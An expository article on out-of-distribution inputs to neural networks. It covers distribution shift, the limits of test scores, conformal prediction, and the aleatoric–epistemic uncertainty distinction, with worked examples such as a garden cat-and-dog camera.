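# Out-of-distribution inputs to neural networks: epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and the failure to extrapolate

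## What an out-of-distribution input is, and why test scores do not cover it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input to a machine-learning model comes from a different probability distribution than the model's training examples. A neural network can do very well on held-out examples and then fail on photographs from another camera or tissue slides from another hospital.

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output $f(x)$. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs some function of the sum $z$. In the common rectified linear unit (ReLU), that function is $\max(0, z)$, so the unit outputs zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise.

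Fitting the network requires examples with known answers and a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the right answer. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for particle physicists, describes a detector whose readings come from either electrons or protons. A simulator produces labelled readings, and gradient descent changes the network's weights in small steps to lower the training loss, which is the average loss on those readings. The test loss is the average loss on labelled examples not used for fitting. If the test loss is far above the training loss, the network has learned chance patterns in its training set.

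A network that sorts inputs into classes ends with one number $a_k$ per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. With two classes, logits of 4 and 1 give a confidence of about 0.95. The probabilities of the training classes always sum to 1, so none is left for "something else". People who use a score to pick out OOD inputs usually report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random OOD input scores above a random in-distribution one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

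### The training distribution and its support

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples are assumed to come from. Its support is the set of inputs where its density is above zero, as defined in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023). People tend to call four different situations "out of distribution", and an invented example helps distinguish them. A household puts a camera in its garden and trains a classifier to tell cats from dogs. Of the photographs, 99% show the garden by day and 1% show it at night under a lamp. The camera has no infrared mode.

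A night photograph is rare in the training distribution but still inside its support. The network has seen a few like it, and collecting more data from the same distribution would add others. Outlier detection methods look for such rare inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that an input from a low-density region of the training distribution does not necessarily mean that the distribution has shifted.

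An infrared photograph from a neighbour's camera lies outside the support, so no amount of further data from the garden camera would include one. Such a photograph is an OOD input in the strict sense, and predicting its label is extrapolation.

Suppose that winter comes and half of the photographs now show the garden at night. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. Each of these night photographs could have appeared in the training set. Covariate shift can also produce inputs outside the support of the training distribution, as it would if the household bought an infrared camera.

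Semantic shift occurs when an input's correct class was not among the training classes. Li and colleagues give the example of an airplane shown to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. Either label is wrong, but the network may still be confident if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

Being rare or outside the support is a property of a single input, while the two shifts are changes in the whole stream of inputs, so one photograph can fit more than one of these categories. A lamp-lit photograph taken in winter is OOD in the wide sense because it comes from a new distribution, even though nothing about the photograph itself is new. Dogs might also become rarer while each animal looks the same as before. Duarte and colleagues note that a classifier's probabilities then become wrong, because they reflect the class frequencies in the training set.

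### What a test score estimates

The argument that a good test score leaves behaviour on OOD inputs open has four premises, most of them close to being definitions.

A test score estimates an average under the training distribution, $P$. If $\ell_f(x)$ is the expected loss of the network $f$ at input $x$, the test loss approaches the risk, $R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_f(x)]$, as the test set grows. With 10,000 test photographs, a measured error rate of 2% estimates the error rate under $P$ precisely, with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, call this a narrow guarantee because it covers only further draws from $P$.

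The loss under another distribution is the same average with different weights. Let $Q$ be the distribution of inputs after a covariate shift, and let $p$ and $q$ be the two densities. Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ gives

$$R_Q(f) = \int \ell_f(x)\, q(x)\, dx = \int \ell_f(x)\, \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\, p(x)\, dx = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\, \ell_f(x)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The density ratio $w(x)$ is large where inputs have become more common and small where they have become rarer. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the plain average loss over examples from $P$ is a biased estimate of the risk under $Q$, and that weighting each example's loss by $w(x)$ removes the bias if the ratio is known. The ratio can grow without limit even when $P$ and $Q$ have the same support. In the paper's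 example, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the new inputs have density $-\log x$, so the ratio goes to infinity as $x$ approaches 0.

Outside the support the ratio has no finite value, since $p(x)$ is zero there. Statistical work on covariate shift therefore begins by ruling the case out. *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* (2026), for one, requires "absolute continuity": the new distribution may give no probability to any set of inputs to which the training distribution gives none. Fang and colleagues proved what happens without the condition. If the training support covers the new one, the weighted training loss equals the new risk. If it does not, then for every classifier with a positive loss

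$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\, \ell_f(x)\big] + \int_{\text{outside}} \ell_f(x)\, q(x)\, dx,$$

and the weighted loss is always too low, by exactly the loss on the part that the training data never reached. (Their proof covers changes in the joint distribution of inputs and labels; the formula here is the version for inputs alone.) They illustrate the point with a square cut into four smaller squares of red and blue points. The training data fill the two squares on the left and the new data fill all four. Every training point then has the same weight, one half, so weighting changes nothing about which classifier wins. In one layout of the points the weighted method did well anyway, and in another it failed completely. Their own remedy works in both, and it works by adding labelled points from the squares that were missing.

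The remaining premise is that two functions can agree everywhere on the support and differ anywhere else. With ReLU units this takes one line to show. Choose a weighted sum of the pixels, $s(x)$, that stays below some limit $b$ for every photograph in the support and exceeds it for some infrared photographs. Then compare the network $f$ with

$$g(x) = f(x) + c \cdot \max(0,\, s(x) - b),$$

where the extra term goes into the logit for "dog". The added unit outputs zero on every photograph that the garden camera can take, so $f$ and $g$ have the same training loss and the same test loss, to the last digit, on any test set from $P$. On the infrared photographs that exceed the limit, $g$ can favour "dog" as strongly as one likes, depending on $c$. Nor does training settle the matter. A unit that is silent on all the training data receives no gradient, and gradient descent leaves $c$ at its starting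 value unless the procedure also shrinks unused weights.

Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, and a milder form of it occurs in real networks. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers trained to find tumours in infrared images of prostate tissue with others trained on versions of the images that kept only an overall spectrum and no spatial detail. Their test accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point, but the two kinds of network gave different answers on about 16% of the test images, so they had learned rather different functions.

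### Ninety-nine days and one night

The garden camera shows how much room a test score leaves even when no input lies outside the support. Suppose that the classifier has a test error of 2%. If $e_d$ and $e_n$ are its error rates by day and by night, the score establishes only that

$$0.99\, e_d + 0.01\, e_n = 0.02.$$

One solution is $e_n = 1$ and $e_d \approx 0.0101$, which means the classifier is wrong about every night photograph and about 1% of the others. In winter, when half of the photographs are taken at night, its error rate is $0.5 \times 0.0101 + 0.5 \times 1$, or about 50.5%. Another solution is $e_n = 0$ and $e_d \approx 0.0202$, which gives a winter error rate of about 1%. Both solutions, and all those between them, are consistent with the reported score of 2%.

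General theory does not rule out large errors either. Miller and colleagues cite the standard guarantee that accuracy can change by no more than the distance between the two distributions. Measured by total variation (the largest difference in probability that the distributions assign to any one set of inputs), the distance here is 0.49. The guarantee therefore allows an error of up to 51%, and the error in the example is within half a percentage point of that limit. If two distributions do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the guarantee places no limit on the error.

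The household could score the night photographs separately, which is sound practice, but the test set has few of them. The density ratio $w$ is about 0.505 for day photographs and 50 for night ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a common rule of thumb for how many examples a weighted sample is worth, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. For a test set of 9,900 day and 100 night photographs, this comes to about 396, so the 10,000 test photographs provide roughly as much information about winter as 400 photographs taken in winter would. They provide no information about infrared photographs, however finely the test set is split.

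None of this proves that a network will fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that an unbiased estimate of the risk on new inputs generally requires weighting, but finding the best predictor may not, if the relation between input and output is stable and the model has the right form. For example, a physicist who fits a straight line to a linear process can extrapolate safely, but knowing that this is safe requires knowledge of the process that the test score does not provide.

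### Is every new input an extrapolation?

One objection is that "outside" the training data covers too many inputs. Traditionally, a prediction counts as extrapolation if the input lies outside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest region that contains all of them and the straight line between any two of its points. Inside the hull, it counts as interpolation. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that almost every prediction a modern network makes is extrapolation by this definition, and that extrapolation therefore cannot be what makes networks fail.

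Balestriero and colleagues start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi. For $N$ points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, as $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and almost surely outside it if $N$ is below. At $d = 100$ the threshold is about eleven trillion points. Real images do not fill a ball, but they found that lying on a much simpler surface does not help if that surface is curved. Even for data along a one-dimensional curve, the number of points needed for the hull to contain new points depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve.

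They also looked at the internal features of a trained network. A ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, turns each image into 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images of ImageNet (a collection of photographs in a thousand classes) fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers the share fell to 26%, and with 30 to 1%.

The geometric argument is correct, and earlier papers had made parts of it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that in high dimensions, a model has to go outside the convex hull even for new examples from its training distribution. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) says the hull is useless as a test once there are more dimensions than data points. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that image classification involves extrapolating beyond the hull,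 but calls the extent "significant yet limited" because pixel values are bounded.

But the objection applies only to the hull, which is defined by a particular sample of points, and not to the support, which is defined by the distribution. Suppose that all inputs lie on a circle. A new point on the circle falls outside the polygon formed by the training points, even though it is an ordinary draw from the training distribution. The centre of the circle falls inside the polygon, but no input ever occurs there. Using the hull to decide which points are out of distribution would misclassify both. Low test error outside the hull is what we should expect from the argument above, because test images come from $P$. Balestriero and colleagues themselves end by calling for better geometrical definitions of interpolation and extrapolation that match how well models perform.

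Defining "outside" by the support has two difficulties. The first is that we observe only samples, not the support itself, and Fang and colleagues warn that the usual statistical tests for a shift cannot tell whether the support has changed or only the frequencies within it. The second is that many textbook distributions, including the normal, give some density to every number, so no number lies outside their support. If training inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the new inputs follow the same distribution shifted up by $\delta$, the ratio is finite everywhere, but by the rule of thumb above, $n$ examples are worth only about $n e^{-\delta^2}$. For a shift of three standard deviations, 10,000 examples are worth about one. It is therefore better to treat the edge of the support as the far end of a scale, since a region can be practically empty well before its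 density reaches zero.

### When accuracy does carry over

A more serious objection, from experiment, is that ordinary training may seldom find the functions that agree on the support and differ greatly elsewhere, even though they exist in theory. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and measured the accuracy of each on a test set from its training distribution and on a second test set from a different one. They plotted one accuracy against the other, rescaling both axes with the probit transform (the inverse of the cumulative normal curve).

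On many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost on a straight line. The line explained 99.5% of the variance for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored on CIFAR-10.1, a careful re-creation of its test set. It explained 99.6% for ImageNet and its re-creation, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing the model type, training time or training set size moved a model along the line but hardly ever off it. Accuracy was often substantially lower on the new data, but the ranking of the models carried over.

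Miller and colleagues also reported that the pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides for tumour detection. The new slides came from a hospital that contributed no training slides and stained and scanned its tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new one. The spread remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

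Later work found datasets on which the trend bends or reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that better accuracy in distribution sometimes goes with worse accuracy outside it, so choosing models by their ordinary test score can miss the most robust ones. A commonly suspected cause is spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) deliberately produced a reversal by combining such a feature with wrong labels in the training set. The two accuracies rose together at low levels of label noise, but at high levels accuracy outside the distribution fell as accuracy within it rose. Stopping training before the networks memorised the wrong labels restored the usual trend.

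In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a good trend over a whole dataset might hide a bad one over part of it. They searched standard OOD test sets for the subset of images with the lowest correlation between the two accuracies. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. On wildlife photographs from a new camera location, it was 0.89 over all the images and −0.77 over a subset of up to 1,000. The photographs outside that subset tended to show a bobcat in the middle of the frame by daylight, while those in it showed animals half hidden or caught in infrared, conditions close to those of the garden camera.

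A search for the lowest correlation will tend to find a low one, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so image difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The extent of the reversal also varies a lot between datasets. On PACS, which tests classifiers of photographs and paintings on sketches, they could reverse the trend only on about 250 of 3,929 images. The preprint said that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of lumping unlike examples together, while the abstract of the conference version more cautiously says that it "can be".

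These results don't overturn the argument about test scores. Among the many functions that fit the same data, ordinary training seems to pick ones that behave alike under mild shifts, and for a re-created test set the ordinary score is a good guide to which model is better. But to know whether that holds for a given shift, someone has to collect labelled examples from the shifted data. A shortcut is to use unlabelled examples and estimate accuracy from how often pairs of models agree. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that this works almost perfectly when there is no spurious correlation. When there is one, agreement is higher than accuracy, so the shortcut overestimates accuracy just when a warning is needed.

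### Conformal prediction rests on the same premise

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns the output of any model, good or bad, into a set of predictions that contains the true value at a chosen rate. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data distribution, but its guarantee does not cover out-of-distribution inputs. In the simplest version, the user sets aside $n$ labelled examples that were not used to fit the model and computes a score for each that measures the model's error, such as $|y - f(x)|$. For a target of 90%, the cut-off is the score with rank $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, counting from the smallest. The prediction for a new input is every value of $y$ whose score would not exceed the cut-off. For a classifier, the result is a set of classes.

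With 99 calibration examples, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If the new example is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally probable, then its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off. This proof requires exchangeability but assumes nothing about the quality of the network. A new input from a different distribution is not exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the proof does not apply to it.

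Tibshirani and colleagues tested prediction intervals with a target coverage of 90% on a NASA dataset of 1,503 observations of airfoil noise. Over 5,000 random splits, the intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time on ordinary test points, but only 82.2% of the time on test points resampled to favour certain inputs. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports that the coverage guarantee also failed on Camelyon17 slides from clinics outside the training set. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee.

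Even without a shift, the guarantee is an average over the whole distribution, so, like a test score, it can hide failures on some kinds of input. Mehrtens and colleagues imagine a skin-disease classifier whose patients are 95% white and 5% black. Coverage could be 92% for the white patients and 62% for the black patients and still meet a 90% guarantee. In the garden example, the guarantee would also hold with about 91% coverage by day and none at night, but coverage would then fall to about 45% in a winter when half the photographs were taken at night. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a method reaches 90% coverage by covering every familiar kind of example and failing systematically on the unfamiliar ones.

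The correction again uses the density ratio. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) weights each calibration score by this ratio in an example much like the garden, where the frequencies of two groups change. On the airfoil data, this weighting brought coverage back to 90.8%, but Tibshirani and colleagues had to supply the true ratio, and the results varied more between splits. Their method also requires the new distribution to stay within the support of the old one.

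Near the edge of the support, the weighted method can stop giving informative answers. It gives the new input a weight, $w(x) / (\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x))$, and attaches that weight to an infinite score. Once the weight exceeds 10%, the cut-off for 90% coverage is infinite and the prediction set contains every class. With 1,000 calibration photographs from the garden, 10 of them taken at night, a new night photograph has a weight of about 5%, so the method can still give an informative answer. With 100 calibration photographs, only one of them taken at night, the weight is a third and the answer is "cat or dog". However large the calibration set, the answer is also "cat or dog" if the new photograph's ratio is high enough. To get even that answer for an infrared photograph, the household would have to supply an enormous ratio, and so would have to know already that the photograph is out of distribution.

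## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty: definitions and disputed cases

Many researchers hope to detect unusual inputs by measuring how uncertain the model is about each input, so that users don't have to recognise them on their own. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness in the outcome, and more examples of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce.

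Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers, head and tail: how a coin will land, and what the Swahili word "kichwa" means. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. A dictionary settles the meaning of the word, but even the best model of a fair coin can only give probabilities.

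The garden camera can produce both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Some photographs show a furry shape behind a hedge that could be either animal, and a classifier that has seen thousands of such shapes will still be unsure about the next one, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric. The classifier may be just as unsure about a hairless cat because none has ever visited the garden. That uncertainty is epistemic, and a few labelled photographs of hairless cats would help.

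If a model has to answer at once, the reason for its uncertainty may not matter, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesian statisticians often argue this way. The reason matters when someone can decline to decide or collect more data first. For example, labelling more shapes behind the hedge would waste the household's time, because more labels would not reduce the uncertainty about them.

### Two meanings of probability

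The distinction is much older than machine learning. Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, reviews Ian Hacking's book *The Emergence of Probability*, which starts from the two meanings of "probability": a degree of belief and a statistical frequency. A 70% chance of rain might mean that the forecasters are 70% certain of rain, or that it rained on 70% of similar days in the past. Hacking dated this double meaning to around 1660. His critics Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell found that ancient works on rhetoric and divination already contained the ideas about evidence that he thought were new at that time.

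Andrey Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms of probability apply to both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so a probability of one half can describe either a coin that has proved fair over a million tosses or a coin that nobody has examined. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, objected that these are quite different states of knowledge. Much of the later debate in machine learning is about whether a formula can distinguish them.

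*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) finds the two terms in machine-learning papers from 2012 and 2014 but traces their popularity to a few later works. Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), stated that a prediction's total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) applied the idea to image recognition. By 2024, a new preprint with both terms in its title or abstract appeared nearly every day, according to *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts).

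### Entropy, the posterior and two decompositions

Putting numbers on the two kinds requires a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For a prediction over classes, the usual measure is Shannon entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

which has the unit "bit". A 50:50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, a 99:1 prediction about 0.08 bit, and a certain prediction zero.

It also requires some way to represent what the model does not know. Bayesian statistics uses a probability distribution over possible models. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, which could be all the weights of a network or just a coin's chance of heads. Before seeing any data, one gives each value of $\theta$ a prior probability $p(\theta)$. After seeing data $D$, one multiplies the prior by the probability of the data under each $\theta$ and rescales the result to sum to one:

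$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

This is the posterior. Parameter values that made the observed data probable gain weight, and the others lose it. The prediction for a new input $x$ is the average of all the models' predictions, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network. A common substitute is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) gives five to ten networks as the usual number, because training each one takes a lot of computation.

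Averaging the individual predictions hides the reason for the uncertainty. A coin known to be fair and a coin nobody has examined both get a probability of one half for heads. To tell the two cases apart, one has to look at how the individual predictions are spread. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) sets out the two standard ways of doing this.

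For a numerical outcome, the law of total variance splits the variance of the prediction into the mean noise and the variance of the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose two equally plausible models forecast tomorrow's temperature as 10 °C and 14 °C, and each allows for noise with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The mean noise variance is 4, the variance of the two forecasts is also 4, and the total variance is 8.

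For classes, the corresponding formula uses entropy:

$$\underbrace{H\big(p(y \mid x, D)\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the reasoning behind the formula. If we knew the true $\theta$, we would have no uncertainty about the model, so any entropy left in the prediction would be aleatoric. Since $\theta$ is unknown, the formula averages this entropy over the posterior. The difference between the total entropy and that average is the mutual information, $I$, which is the average amount by which learning $\theta$ would lower the prediction's entropy. It is zero when all the models give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree.

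The two decompositions are closely related. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) contains a proof that both are cases of one general law of total variance, with a different notion of distance in each. (For continuous outcomes the likeness is imperfect, because the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative and a variance cannot.)

Suppose that ten classifiers classify the same photograph. If all ten give "dog" a probability of 0.5, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each individual prediction. The mutual information is zero and the whole bit is aleatoric. If five give 0.99 and five give 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit. But each prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.08 bit, so the remaining 0.92 bit is epistemic. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares these cases to a patient consulting several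 doctors, who either all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis or make confident diagnoses that contradict each other.

### A coin about which nothing is known

The formula gives a stranger result for a coin of wholly unknown bias. Let the prior be uniform, so that every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The prediction for the first toss is 50:50, with an entropy of 1 bit. The aleatoric part is the average entropy over all possible biases,

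$$\int_0^1 H(\theta)\, d\theta = \frac{1}{2 \ln 2} \approx 0.72 \text{ bit},$$

which leaves only 0.28 bit as epistemic. Nobody has tossed the coin yet, so one might expect all of the uncertainty to be due to missing knowledge. Changing to the variance formula does not help much, as it makes two thirds of the variance aleatoric and one third epistemic.

The table compares this case with several other beliefs about a coin. All the values are in bits.

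| Belief about the chance of heads | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Either 0.99 or 0.01, equally plausible | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Either 1 or 0, equally plausible | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 (uniform) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Uniform at first, then 5 heads and 5 tails | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Uniform at first, then 10 heads | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

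The value of 0.72 is correct if the coin is drawn from a bag that holds coins of every bias in equal numbers. Even a person who could read the bias off each coin would face 0.72 bit of entropy per toss on average. But a uniform prior can also represent complete ignorance about the coin, in which case all we know is that its true entropy lies between 0 and 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues argue that averaging makes sense for the bag but gives the ignorant learner a precise estimate that it has no grounds for.

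As the last two rows show, the aleatoric part also changes with the data, although the coin stays the same. It rises from 0.72 to 0.94 bit if the first ten tosses split evenly, and falls to 0.36 if they are all heads. If the coin has two heads, its true aleatoric uncertainty is zero throughout. Wimmer and colleagues found the same kind of change in real networks. They trained ensembles of ten networks on between 1% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the aleatoric estimate began high and fell as the training set grew, even though the photographs were no clearer.

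The sharpest disagreement is over the coin that has either two heads or two tails. Its mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible. Wimmer and colleagues object that a person who has narrowed the options to two, and knows that every toss will come out the same, is far from ignorant. They hold that epistemic uncertainty should be highest for the uniform prior, and that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. They also point out that shifting a belief without widening it changes the mutual information. For example, a uniform distribution from 0.45 to 0.85 has higher mutual information than one from 0.3 to 0.7.

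The high score makes sense, though, because a single toss reveals whether the coin has two heads or two tails, and no uncertainty remains after that. If epistemic uncertainty is the part that learning could remove, this coin has as much of it as possible. The wholly unknown coin has much less, because its tosses may well remain random even once its bias is known. Wimmer and colleagues accept the arithmetic but dispute that "uncertainty due to lack of knowledge" and "uncertainty that knowledge would remove" are the same quantity, and the coin shows that they are not. The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty mentions both, and no single number can measure both.

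Some researchers use neither definition and instead treat epistemic uncertainty as high wherever training examples are scarce. The ICLR Blogposts essay notes that the two-headed-or-two-tailed coin has no fixed answer under this view. The answer would depend on how much data lies near the input.

Wimmer and colleagues also proved that, under their preferred definition, total uncertainty cannot be the sum of its epistemic and aleatoric parts. Suppose total and epistemic uncertainty are both measured from 0 to 1 bit, and both are at their maximum before any data arrive. If the two parts added up to the total, the aleatoric part would have to be zero, even if the coin is fair. Wimmer and colleagues suggest treating the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty only as a lower bound on the aleatoric part.

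### Noise that a new measurement removes

Some cases would remain hard to classify even if everyone agreed on a formula. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that uses only a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, and data on a million more houses would not change that. Once the model also receives the location, much of the apparent randomness disappears.

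Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are relative to a setting, which includes the list of input variables. They add that a new input variable can separate classes that used to overlap, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty. But it also makes the model harder to fit, which raises epistemic uncertainty until more data are available.

In engineering, *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) had already defined the labels relative to the person who builds the model. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The ICLR Blogposts essay applies this argument to chatbots. If a user asks for the mains voltage without naming a country, the uncertainty between 120 and 230 volts looks aleatoric because training data cannot settle which is right,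 but it also looks epistemic because the chatbot could settle it by asking which country the user means.

The distinction is relative to the available inputs, but it is not arbitrary. The chatbot's uncertainty about the voltage is aleatoric if the list of inputs is fixed, but not if the chatbot may ask for more. There may also be randomness that no measurement can remove. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) contrasts a die roll, which is predictable in principle from enough detail about the throw, with radioactive decay, which is random by physical law in standard quantum mechanics. The two still behave alike for a network that receives the same inputs in both cases.

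### The wrong kind of model

A model can also be unable to represent the true relation. Suppose $y$ is exactly $x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model is a straight line plus random noise. As the data accumulate, the posterior closes in on the flat line $y = 1/3$ with a noise variance of about 0.089, and the spread between plausible lines goes to zero. By the law of total variance, practically all the uncertainty is then aleatoric, although the data contain no noise.

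Even after infinite data, the best model of a chosen type may still make errors, and researchers disagree about whether this remaining error is epistemic or aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman class it as epistemic because a better choice of model would remove it. The ICLR Blogposts essay quotes others who define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains at that point, which includes this error.

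The labels matter less than the fitted model's behavior at $x = 3$, far outside its data. The model predicts 1/3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, but the true value is 9. Its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, so a user who relied on that estimate of uncertainty would get no warning.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect this kind of misfit to be small for neural networks, because a large network can approximate almost any relation. The remaining uncertainty is about which of the many functions the network can approximate is the right one, and they note that this uncertainty tends to be high when data are sparse. They add that the whole analysis assumes a stable world. One can estimate a coin's bias from repeated tosses, but not if somebody may swap the coin between tosses.

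### Unfamiliar inputs as a third kind

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, argued that a mismatch between training and test data causes a separate kind of uncertainty, which they called distributional. They described data uncertainty as a "known-unknown", because the input resembles the training data and the model can identify it as hard to classify, and distributional uncertainty as an "unknown-unknown", because the input is unlike the training data.

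Their formula inserts an extra layer between the parameters and the outcome. Let $\mu$ be the vector of class probabilities for one input. Then

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \iint \underbrace{p(y \mid \mu)}_{\text{data}}\; \underbrace{p(\mu \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\; \underbrace{p(\theta \mid D)}_{\text{model}}\; d\mu\, d\theta.$$

A single network, called a Prior Network, supplies the middle term. It outputs a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, with one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. The expected probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the $\alpha$s, and a larger sum makes the distribution sharper. With two classes, values of 100 and 100 express near certainty that the chances are even, as with the shape behind the hedge. Values of 1 and 1 give the uniform prior of the unexamined coin. An ordinary softmax classifier would give 50:50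 for both, because its training determines the ratios between the $\alpha$s but not their sum.

To fix the sum, Malinin and Gales trained the network to give sharp distributions for ordinary examples and a flat one for OOD examples. This requires OOD examples to train on, so the household would have to guess in advance what kinds of strange photographs might turn up.

It is doubtful that the third kind is separate from epistemic uncertainty. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the Bayesian framework treats it as part of model uncertainty, their name for epistemic uncertainty. A follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), uses the term "knowledge uncertainty" and gives both "epistemic" and "distributional" as other names for it.

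Haußmann and colleagues likewise class this uncertainty as epistemic, along with uncertainty from random variation in training, limited data and the wrong type of model. But they note that more data from the original domain will not reduce it, so the household would need infrared photographs or outside knowledge. Defining aleatoric uncertainty merely as whatever more data of the same kind cannot remove is therefore risky, because that definition would class the uncertainty about an infrared photograph as aleatoric.

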